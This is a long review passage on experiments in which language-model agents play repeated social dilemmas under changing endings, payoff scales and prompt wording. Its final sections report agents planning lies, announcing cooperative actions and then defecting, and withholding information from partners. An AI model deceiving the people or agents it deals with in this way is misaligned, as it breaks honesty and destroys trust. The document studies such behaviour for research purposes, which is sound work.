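Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's laboratory experiment on random and fixed endings with six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In some sessions, another round followed with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In others, they told the agents in the prompt that the game would last one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those probabilities produce. The same agents played all three lengths, in rising order in one session and falling order in another, with a new partner for each game.

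The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, so the threshold is 35/65, or about 0.54. Steady cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only at δ = 0.75, and not when the players know which round is last. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves by Dal Bó's human participants, by the six models together and by one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Ending | People | Six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
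|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 100 |
| One round, announced | 10.3 | 16.2 | 37.5 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 100 |
| Two rounds, announced | 10.1 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| δ = 0.75 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 98.7 |
| Four rounds, announced | 21.4 | 24.0 | 30.5 |

People cooperated four times as often at δ = 0.75 as at δ = 0. The models' average cooperation rate rose by less than five points from δ = 0 to δ = 0.75, and it fell slightly between 0.5 and 0.75, where theory predicts the change.

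The first two rows describe the same game, since a game with zero chance of another round lasts one round. People treated the two versions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a continuation probability of zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future was enough to bring out a cooperative habit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated on nearly every move when the game ended at random, whatever the probability δ of another round, but on about a third of its moves or fewer when the prompt announced the number of rounds. The random endings alone would have made it look like a principled cooperator. But a game with δ = 0 lasts one round, just like a game announced as one round long, and it is hard to think of a principle that would apply to only one of them.

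The average also includes models that barely cooperated. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, cooperated on at most 9 percent of moves in any condition. That matches the theory for the short games, but they did not start cooperating at δ = 0.75 either. The samples are small, with no more than 32 moves per model in each one-round condition, and Zheng and colleagues warn that minor wording changes could alter the results.

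### Newer models at a known last round

An announced ending shortens the future of a single partnership with each round, which Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments could not do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models this way in ten-round games. In comparable experiments, people cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round.

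The models fell into three groups. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 56.9 percent of the time in round 10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in round 1, stayed above 54 percent through round 9, and never cooperated in round 10. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best reply to a partner that plays tit-for-tat, whereas the textbook unravelling argument predicts defection from the start. With Axelrod's payoffs, which Affonso also used for the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that waits until round 10 to defect earns 3 + 5 = 8 from such a partner over the last two rounds, while one that defects in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds would have given an observer little warning that it would defect in the tenth. Affonso connects the pattern to the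 model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a committed one until its reputation is no longer useful.

Claude's 57 percent is harder to interpret. Claude's partners included other models and fixed strategies, some of which defect early, so part of its decline from round 1 may be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end. In its written reasons for the last round, Claude still cites fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso reads this as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices.

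Some models reduce their cooperation more gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents act as firms choosing how much to produce, and their cooperation declines as the known end of the game approaches.

Researchers have paid less attention to random endings with recent models. Tewolde and colleagues found that varying δ made little difference to how well repetition sustained cooperation. None of these experiments covers the models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026, and the results may not apply to them, because cooperation can change sharply between generations. In Affonso's results, it fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent over successive generations of OpenAI's smaller models, while it rose from 8 to 57 percent among Google's Flash models.

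### What it can mean when an agent does not react

An agent may keep cooperating because it never learned how long the game would last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played fifteen rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and between 89 and 95 percent of their moves were cooperative through the last round. The first version of the paper scored this as a departure from backward induction, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round and didn't say which round would be the last. The revised version withdraws the comparison because cooperating is reasonable for an agent that expects the game to continue.

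An agent may also know how likely the match is to end and give that no weight. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a sample of the agents' written rationales. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, Gemini referred to the ending in 146 of 148 rationales and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the 75 percent chance but still cooperated, reasoning that this might build trust if the match continued.

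Only one of Gemini's 146 rationales led to cooperation, and it contained a mistake. Gemini put the expected length of the match at four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. Four rounds would have been right if the match had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, in which case cooperation can be worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the written reasoning determines the move. One mistake can't prove that, but it is what one would expect if Gemini was calculating.

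A third explanation is imitation. The training data of a language model contains many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, and a model might reproduce whatever usually follows the phrase "repeated game" without working anything out. Payne and Alloui-Cros counter that Gemini and GPT-4o mini played very differently, although they were presumably trained on the same literature, and that they could not have learned from any text how to play against each other. The first point is weaker than it looks, because two companies can train different habits into models that share training data. The collapse of Gemini's cooperation at 75 percent is better evidence, although the advice to defect when a game is nearly over is also common in the literature.

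Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tried to separate imitation from calculation. The agents were models of six sizes from Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 family. They played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens per round when the prompt described an indefinite game with a stated chance of continuing than when it described a finite one. This is consistent with an agent that values the future. But when the prompt explicitly identified the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings that Teo tried. An agent that had worked out why a longer game favors cooperation should have recognized that this reason no longer applied in the last round.

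Teo concludes that the model responds to the kind of game it is playing but does not work out how far into the game it is. The smaller models did not respond even to the kind of game. Affonso's Gemini models clearly do react to the last round, and Teo suggests that this ability appears only in models larger than those Teo tested. If so, imitation may be a much better explanation for steady behavior in older and smaller agents than in current ones.

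### Agents that calculate what the future is worth

Some models seem able to weigh the future but do so only when prompted. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behavior among language-model agents, added a description that emphasized the long run. A reasoning model then cooperated more, and more steadily, with a generous partner, but its cooperation with an exploitative partner still collapsed. Models trained mainly to follow instructions hardly changed their behavior.

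Kang went further and built the calculation into the agent. Kang first derived thresholds for five games, each being the lowest δ at which cooperation is worthwhile. The thresholds differ, so shortening the future by the same amount affects some partnerships much more than others. In one game, a seller can deliver good or bad quality to a regular customer. The seller earns 3 a round by being honest, or 4 once by cheating and nothing afterwards, because the customer stops buying. Honesty is worthwhile if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4, so the threshold is 0.25. It is 0.4 for Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, and only about 0.16 for two brands that take turns running promotions and punish a breach with a two-round price war. In a fourth game, where two players merely want to coordinate, the threshold is 0.

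In the remaining game, a helper supports a recipient who is supposed to work in return. Working lowers the recipient's payoff by 1 each round. A recipient that shirks avoids this loss for one round, but the helper then withdraws support and the recipient loses 2 in every later round. This deters shirking when δ is at least 0.5. The helper must also be willing to carry out the threat. Withholding support earns it 1 a round, while relenting earns 2 immediately and nothing after that, so the helper will withhold support only if δ is at least 0.5. A shorter future can therefore break this partnership by making the punishment not worth carrying out.

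Kang then had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small model from 2026, play each game for at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Agents that chose a move directly, or after predicting their partner's next move, were never on the cooperative path in rounds 190 to 200 of any of the five games. A third kind of agent identified its partner's strategy from a list, and a program then simulated different replies over many rounds and picked the best. These agents kept to the cooperative path at least 99.5 percent of the time. When they had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, they still kept to it 73 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

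The program evaluated the later rounds for the model, and the prompt supplied both the cooperative strategy and the expectation that the partner would follow it. Still, the experiment shows that a model that fails to cooperate when it looks one move ahead can sustain a partnership with this kind of help. An agent built this way is an opportunistic cooperator by design, because it picks whichever reply scores highest. If δ fell below 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma, it should defect. Kang's random endings all used a δ of 0.75, which is above all five thresholds, so they do not test whether it would defect.

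## How agents behave when the stakes or the payoffs change

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the cooperation threshold, (T − R) / (T − P), because both differences grow tenfold. Nor does it change any other prediction that standard game theory makes about the game. An experimenter can therefore use this change as a placebo, since agents that respond only to incentives should ignore it. If the tested agents react to it, their reactions to other payoff changes become harder to interpret.

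### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation, with the last round known in advance. The payoffs were penalties (T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10), so lower was better. The researchers multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and wrote the prompt in five languages. Each prompt also contained a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The data cover 10,000 games.

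The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors, in percent. The persona effect is the cooperation rate of agents with the cooperative persona minus that of agents with the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 | −22 | +21 |
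| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were smallest and mostly cooperated when they were at their original size. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, Qwen3 cooperated slightly less, and the other two models' cooperation rose and fell without a clear trend. Averaging the five models hides much of this because their cooperation rates often move in opposite directions. Noise also accounts for some of the gap between the highest and lowest of each model's ten measurements. Judging by the margins of error, chance alone would give Claude a gap of around five points. Its measured gap of 8.1 points is statistically significant but small.

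A principle could make an agent sensitive to scale. Suppose an agent treats betraying its partner as a loss of 3 points, whatever the stakes. In a single round at the original scale, defecting on a cooperator reduces its penalty by 2 points, so it cooperates. At ten times the scale, defecting reduces its penalty by 20 points, so it defects. An agent like this would cooperate less as the payoffs grew. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated more, and Qwen3's cooperation rate fell by less than ten percentage points while the penalties grew 100,000-fold.

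At the two smallest factors, where no number in the payoff table was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona. With larger numbers, Claude and Gemini followed the persona as expected, while Qwen3 and Grok reversed it at every scale. Han and colleagues think the story is the most likely reason for the reversal in Qwen3 and Grok, since a suspect can cooperate with either an accomplice or the interrogator. The story alone can't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed the persona only at the smallest scales, because they read the same story at every scale. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the persona as intended throughout.

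The cause of the scale effect is unknown. Models may process decimals below 1 differently because such payoffs are rare in their training data. This would fit with most of the change occurring at or below the original scale. However, adding a decimal place changed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation by only about one point. Grok's cooperation rate already varied by 76 points on the opening move, before there was any history to react to, so the effect probably begins with how the model processes the payoff table.

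### Raising the benefits of cooperation

Some models respond to a change in payoffs roughly as a calculation would predict. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each agent how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, for example 70 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

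Many of the agents reasoned that they should cooperate when *b*, the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, is above one half. They assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect, so cooperating would earn 2*b* on average, compared with 1 for mutual defection. This reasoning is controversial because an agent's choice does not cause its partner to choose the same, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini tended to make this objection and defected at every similarity score.

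Kundu and colleagues then made cooperation more valuable by giving each player 3 or 7 extra points when its partner cooperated. The cost of cooperating stayed at 1. With *k* extra points, R becomes 2 + *k* and T becomes 3 + *k*, and the condition becomes

b > 1 / (2 + k)

The switching point falls from 50 percent to 20 percent with 3 extra points, and to about 11 percent with 7. Most of the models also started cooperating at lower similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted too, but its cooperation fell again near 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting.

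The grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs is also 1 / (2 + *k*), with δ in place of *b*, so the same extra points would make a repeated partnership easier to sustain. But the models in this experiment did not play repeatedly and had no partner to lose, so it shows only that they can weigh a larger benefit against a fixed loss. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the welfare of both players, which suggests that they cooperated opportunistically.

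Kundu and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 3 and by 10 and saw no qualitative change. This is roughly consistent with the previous experiment, in which no model's rate changed by more than 7 points between factors of 1 and 10. With ten samples per condition, they could hardly have detected a shift of that size. Rescaling the payoffs seems to affect behavior mostly when the numbers fall below 1.

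### A risk that agents ignored

In other experiments, agents kept contributing to a joint effort that no longer benefited them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all the players lost what they had left with probability *p*.

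If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does better by reaching the target when *p* is above one half and by contributing nothing when it is below. In the earlier notation, R stays at 20 while P falls from 36 when *p* is 10 percent to 4 when *p* is 90 percent.

Six copies of each of five models played at eleven levels of risk. All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed close to 20 units at every level above zero, and their average contribution differed by at most 0.2 units between low and high risk. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

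A very cautious player might accept a certain 20 units over a 90 percent chance of 40, to avoid the 10 percent chance of getting nothing. But caution can't explain why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed when *p* was zero, because there was no loss to prevent. The usual prompt called the pool a "climate account" and gave the player no goal, so Huynh and colleagues tried a neutral version, then one that also said only the player's own final cash mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units.

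| Model | No risk, usual prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Neutral wording alone changed little. Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed a small amount at low risk and the full share at high risk.

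In separate calls that had no effect on the game, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether reaching the target or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet their contributions hardly changed. Models may calculate when asked for a comparison but fall back on an equal split when asked for a move. It is hard to attribute the steady contributions to a principle, because the agents paid into a fund that protected nobody, and one sentence about cash was enough to stop Claude and Gemini from doing so.

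The agents reacted more to their partners than to the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues paired one model with five scripted players who always contributed 0, always 2 or always 4. The partners' script explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for the four models other than Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with the script, explained at most 5 percent, although it would have explained half for an agent that always chose the best response. In these models, a change in a partner's behavior may therefore threaten a partnership more than a change in the stakes does. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in 11 of 30 games. The Qwen3 agent usually contributed nothing in the last round.

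Han and several other researchers worked on both this experiment and the payoff-scaling one, so the two are not fully independent. Most of the models in both are small and inexpensive, and Qwen3 and Grok ran without a reasoning mode. In the similarity experiments, more reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the predicted ones, so larger models with time to reason might adjust to risk even though these did not.

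### Wording can matter more than payoffs

Changing a payoff also changes the text of the prompt, which can have a large effect on its own. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs at Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0 for ten rounds and changed only the presentation of the prompt. Each agent had a persona that described it as strategic and intent on maximizing its payoff. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98 percent of moves when this description was a plain paragraph, but on only 23 percent when it was a bullet list with the same meaning.

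The researchers also presented the game in moral terms or in terms of risk, and laid out the history of play as a table or as a story. The largest shifts in cooperation between two versions, in percentage points, were:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
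| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The shifts for history were not statistically significant for Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek, nor was Gemini's shift for framing. Some effects were larger when a model played a copy of itself. Switching from a paragraph to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted partners such as tit-for-tat, and by 75 points against a copy. If the list makes both copies slightly quicker to defect, each also has more defections to respond to. For DeepSeek, however, the effect of the switch was smaller against a copy.

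Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in all four experiments, so its results can be roughly compared. Changing the layout of its one-paragraph persona while keeping the same content shifted its cooperation by 78 points. Multiplying every payoff by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 shifted it by 8 points. Raising the risk of losing everything from 10 to 90 percent also had less effect than the layout change, leaving its contributions almost unchanged. A larger benefit from cooperation clearly changed its behavior only in the one-shot game. These comparisons are approximate because the games and measures differ, and each shift is the largest among a different number of conditions.

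*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper based on the same kind of experiment. It distinguishes design-level changes, which alter the simulated situation, from representation-level changes, which alter only its description. Raising T, the temptation payoff, is a design-level change, while multiplying all the payoffs by the same number is a representation-level change. If cooperation falls after T rises from 5 to 7, an experimenter can attribute the fall to the stronger temptation only after checking that representation-level changes, such as rescaling the payoffs or changing the layout, don't cause a fall of similar size.

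### Payoffs that change during a partnership

In all of these experiments, the payoffs stayed the same throughout each game. The researchers compared agents that faced different payoffs from the start, which shows how an agent plays under fixed payoffs but not how two agents respond when the payoffs change after many rounds of cooperation. By that point, the agents have a record of cooperation and perhaps promises to each other, and each agent's partner may also know about the change.

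The record of earlier moves could slow agents' reaction to new payoffs. In all five models in the payoff-scaling experiment, an agent's next move was more closely linked to its own previous move than to its partner's. This may be habit, in which case agents might keep cooperating for some time after the payoffs stop favoring it, or it may only reflect that some agents cooperate throughout a game and others defect throughout. On the other hand, a message announcing new payoffs draws more attention to them than a list in the opening prompt does, so agents might react more strongly than the comparisons between games suggest.

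The experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel described earlier gives some evidence about people, whose cooperation fell quickly once the payoffs changed. A controlled experiment of this kind on frontier language models may not exist yet. Payoffs change during a run of *Vending-Bench 2*, for instance when a supplier goes out of business, but there is no matching run in which everything else stays the same.

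Such an experiment could use the payoffs from the running example in the theory section, T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Two agents would play ten guaranteed rounds, after which each round would lead to another with probability 0.6. Just before round 11, pairs that had cooperated so far would receive one of four unexpected messages about the payoffs from then on.

| Message before round 11 | Threshold | What a self-interested agent should do |
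|---|---|---|
| The payoffs stay the same | 0.33 | Cooperate |
| All payoffs are ten times larger | 0.33 | Cooperate |
| T rises from 8 to 11 | 0.56 | Cooperate only if at least two-thirds sure of its partner |
| P rises from 2 to 5 | 0.67 | Defect |

The second message is the placebo. Other pairs would play under the new payoffs from the first round, and the difference between the two groups would show how much the shared history matters. An agent's memory of the partnership is usually text, so experimenters could also edit it, which they can't do with people. They could delete the ten cooperative rounds from the prompt, or insert them into the prompt of an agent that never played them, and see whether the agent's reaction to the message changes.

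Some pairs should include a scripted partner that cooperates until the agent defects, because with two live agents, a defection in round 12 might be a response to the new payoffs or to the partner's defection in round 11. A separate question, like the ones Huynh and colleagues asked, would check whether the agent had noticed and understood the change. Another check would replace the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes, as Kundu and colleagues did in one version of their one-shot game. None of the four messages changes that ranking, so an agent that considers only the order of the payoffs should respond to all four messages in the same way.

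Finally, the experimenters would need to repeat everything with several layouts of the same prompt. Otherwise, with a model like Claude Haiku 4.5, whether any cooperation was left to test by round 11 could depend on whether the prompt was written as a paragraph or a list.

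## Whether agents keep their promises once breaking them pays

In most of the experiments so far, the agents could make moves but not talk to each other. But agents that trade or share work also tell their partners what they intend to do, and an agent that plans to defect often gains more if its partners expect it to cooperate. For example, Sol gained by cutting its price to $2.14 because the other two models had agreed to charge $2.15.

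### Plans, announcements and actions

An agent that breaks a promise may have lied when making it or changed its mind later. To distinguish these cases, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided each round into three stages. Each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent read all the announcements and privately chose its action. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After the round, each agent saw what the others had announced, done and earned. It gave each of them a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and reread these when planning the next round.

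Comparing the three stages gives four categories. The examples come from the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which each agent orders a cheap or an expensive dish and all agents split the bill equally.

| Category | Plan | Announcement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap |
| Intended deception | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap |
| Impulsive deviation | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive |
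| Premeditated deception | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive |

The last two categories are broken commitments. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement already differed from the plan:

premeditation rate = premeditated / (premeditated + impulsive)

The definition is less clear in games where agents choose a number. If an agent plans to contribute 0 tokens, announces 5, and then contributes 3, the paper's formula counts this as premeditated, but its text does not.

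The experiment tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in six games, each played by five agents over ten rounds. All five agents ran the same model in 18 conditions, and 108 conditions mixed two models. Each of the 126 conditions was repeated twenty times, for a total of about 126,000 decisions.

### How often the agents broke their announcements

The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents in the same-model groups broke. The premeditation rate, calculated from the paper's counts for the four categories, is in parentheses.

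| Game | Rules | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; nobody earns anything if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.2 (28) |
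| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteering pays 0; refusing pays 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens to a pot that grows by half | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link | Earn three times the group's lowest effort minus twice one's own | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (none broken) | 25.0 (75) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3 and 96.7 percent of its announcements, Claude between 0 and 61.9 percent, and Llama between 10.2 and 98.6 percent. Most broken announcements were premeditated, but in four of the seventeen combinations with any broken announcements, fewer than half were.

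Claude's perfect record of keeping promises comes from Weakest Link, a game in which an agent gained nothing by breaking a promise. All five Claude agents chose the maximum effort of 5 in every round and earned 5 each. An agent that cut its effort to 4 would have earned only 4.

In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98 percent of the Llama agents announced they would volunteer. None did, and every agent lost 5. Refusing would have benefited an agent if just one of the others had kept its word.

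Almost all of GPT-5.2's broken announcements in that game were impulsive, and calling them dishonest may be too harsh. Its plan usually matched its announcement, and it changed course after hearing the others. An agent that offers to volunteer and then hears two others offer has a good reason to withdraw. But if several agents reason this way, nobody volunteers. The GPT-5.2 agents earned −0.73 a round on average, and would have earned 0 by volunteering every time.

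### Broken announcements that helped the other agents

In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split the bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the agent that orders it, while the cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one adds $5 of enjoyment and $6 to the bill. The agent pays $1.20 of that $6, so it gains $3.80, and each of the other four pays an extra $1.20.

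| What the five agents order | Payoff for a cheap order | Payoff for an expensive order |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.00 | |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All expensive | | 2.00 |

This game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which ordering the expensive dish counts as defection. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each. Each Llama agent could have gained $3.80 by ordering the expensive dish as announced.

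An agent can therefore break a commitment without defecting. The Llama agents' announcements had no obvious benefit to them, since a threat to order the expensive dish gives the others no reason to order a cheap one. The agents also gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 means the agent will definitely defect or lie. An operator who read only the announcements and trust scores would have concluded that this partnership had collapsed, although it was the most cooperative of the three.

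Llama agents behaved similarly in the El Farol game. They nearly always announced they would go to the bar and then stayed home, earning nothing. Two of them could have gone and earned 10 each. The agents may have been trying to scare each other away, but that is a guess.

### How the rates changed over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in how often agents broke their announcements over time. Some rates started high and stayed there, such as GPT-5.2's in the Diner's Dilemma, which never fell below 90 percent. Others dropped almost at once. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in each later round. Some declined more slowly, like Claude's in the Tragedy of the Commons, which fell from 95 to 41 percent. The rate rose only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10 percent in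 the first round to about a third from the fourth round on.

The rate of broken promises can fall without the agents becoming more cooperative. The Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned almost exactly 2.00 in every round, so they ordered the expensive dish throughout. Their rate fell only because they stopped announcing that they would order the cheap one.

The public goods game shows the difference more fully. Its agents earn, on average, 5 plus half of the group's mean contribution, so readers can calculate the mean contribution from the published payoffs.

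| Public goods game | Announcements broken, first round | Last round | Mean contribution out of 5, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude both became honest, but only Claude started to contribute. Its average trust score rose from 1.00 to 4.19 over the same ten rounds. By the end, GPT-5.2 truthfully announced that it would give almost nothing. Llama's contributions fell by four fifths, but it broke its announcements about as often as before.

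### Groups that mix models

In the mixed groups, one or two agents ran a different model from the rest. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma for a lone agent that announced first, and for its four partners:

| Group | Lone agent | Each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama among four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama among four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 among four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
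| Claude among four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude among four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama lost to both other models, and the gap lasted from the first round through the tenth. A lone Llama agent did worse when it announced last, even though it had more information, earning 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as binding commitments and adjusting to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. When the majority announces the cheap dish, Llama orders it too and pays for the others' expensive meals.

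The results support this account for GPT-5.2 but hardly for Claude. If all four partners order the expensive dish, a lone agent earns 2.00 by doing the same and −1.80 by ordering the cheap one. Llama's average of 0.82 among GPT-5.2 agents therefore means that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds, and its average of 0.02 among Claude agents means that it did so in about 52 percent. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79 percent of their announcements in these groups, so they may well have misled Llama. The Claude agents broke only 14 percent and mostly announced the expensive dish truthfully, yet Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time and earned less.

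A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it did when all five agents were Llama. Shi and colleagues also measured how often each agent's action matched another agent's announcement. In these groups, Claude's actions matched Llama's announcements 80 percent of the time and Llama's matched Claude's 55 percent of the time, the reverse of what the account predicts. But this measure also counts matches where the agent would have taken the same action anyway.

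For groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the appendix shows the Llamas ahead, 4.38 to 1.53. Either adding a second Llama completely changed the outcome, or the two models are swapped in the table, as some neighbouring figures suggest.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did not harm each other, but they did not cooperate either. At first, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, while every agent kept earning the payoff for mutual defection. A high trust score in this experiment means that an agent is predictable, so an agent that always defects can also receive one.

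### Whether the test produces the premeditation

The three-stage prompts may encourage agents to plan a lie. The first prompt tells the agent to maximize its outcome and asks what it will do and, separately, "What will you say in the public announcement?" The agent sees its plan again before it announces and before it acts, so a lie will look premeditated even if the model is only following its earlier text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and call their measure self-reported premeditation.

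In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the protocol was responsible. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources for a settlement and could write to each other freely or stay silent. The prompts presented their goals as a story and never mentioned deception or strategy. The data cover 6,000 agent-rounds.

Premeditation still occurred, but how often depended on the agents' goals. Among agents with competing goals, premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one. Among agents with fully aligned goals, the ratio was roughly the reverse. Planned deception also took a different form than in the three-stage protocol, where an agent has to announce an action and so must lie to hide its plan. Here, between 61 and 93 percent of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead of stating something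 false.

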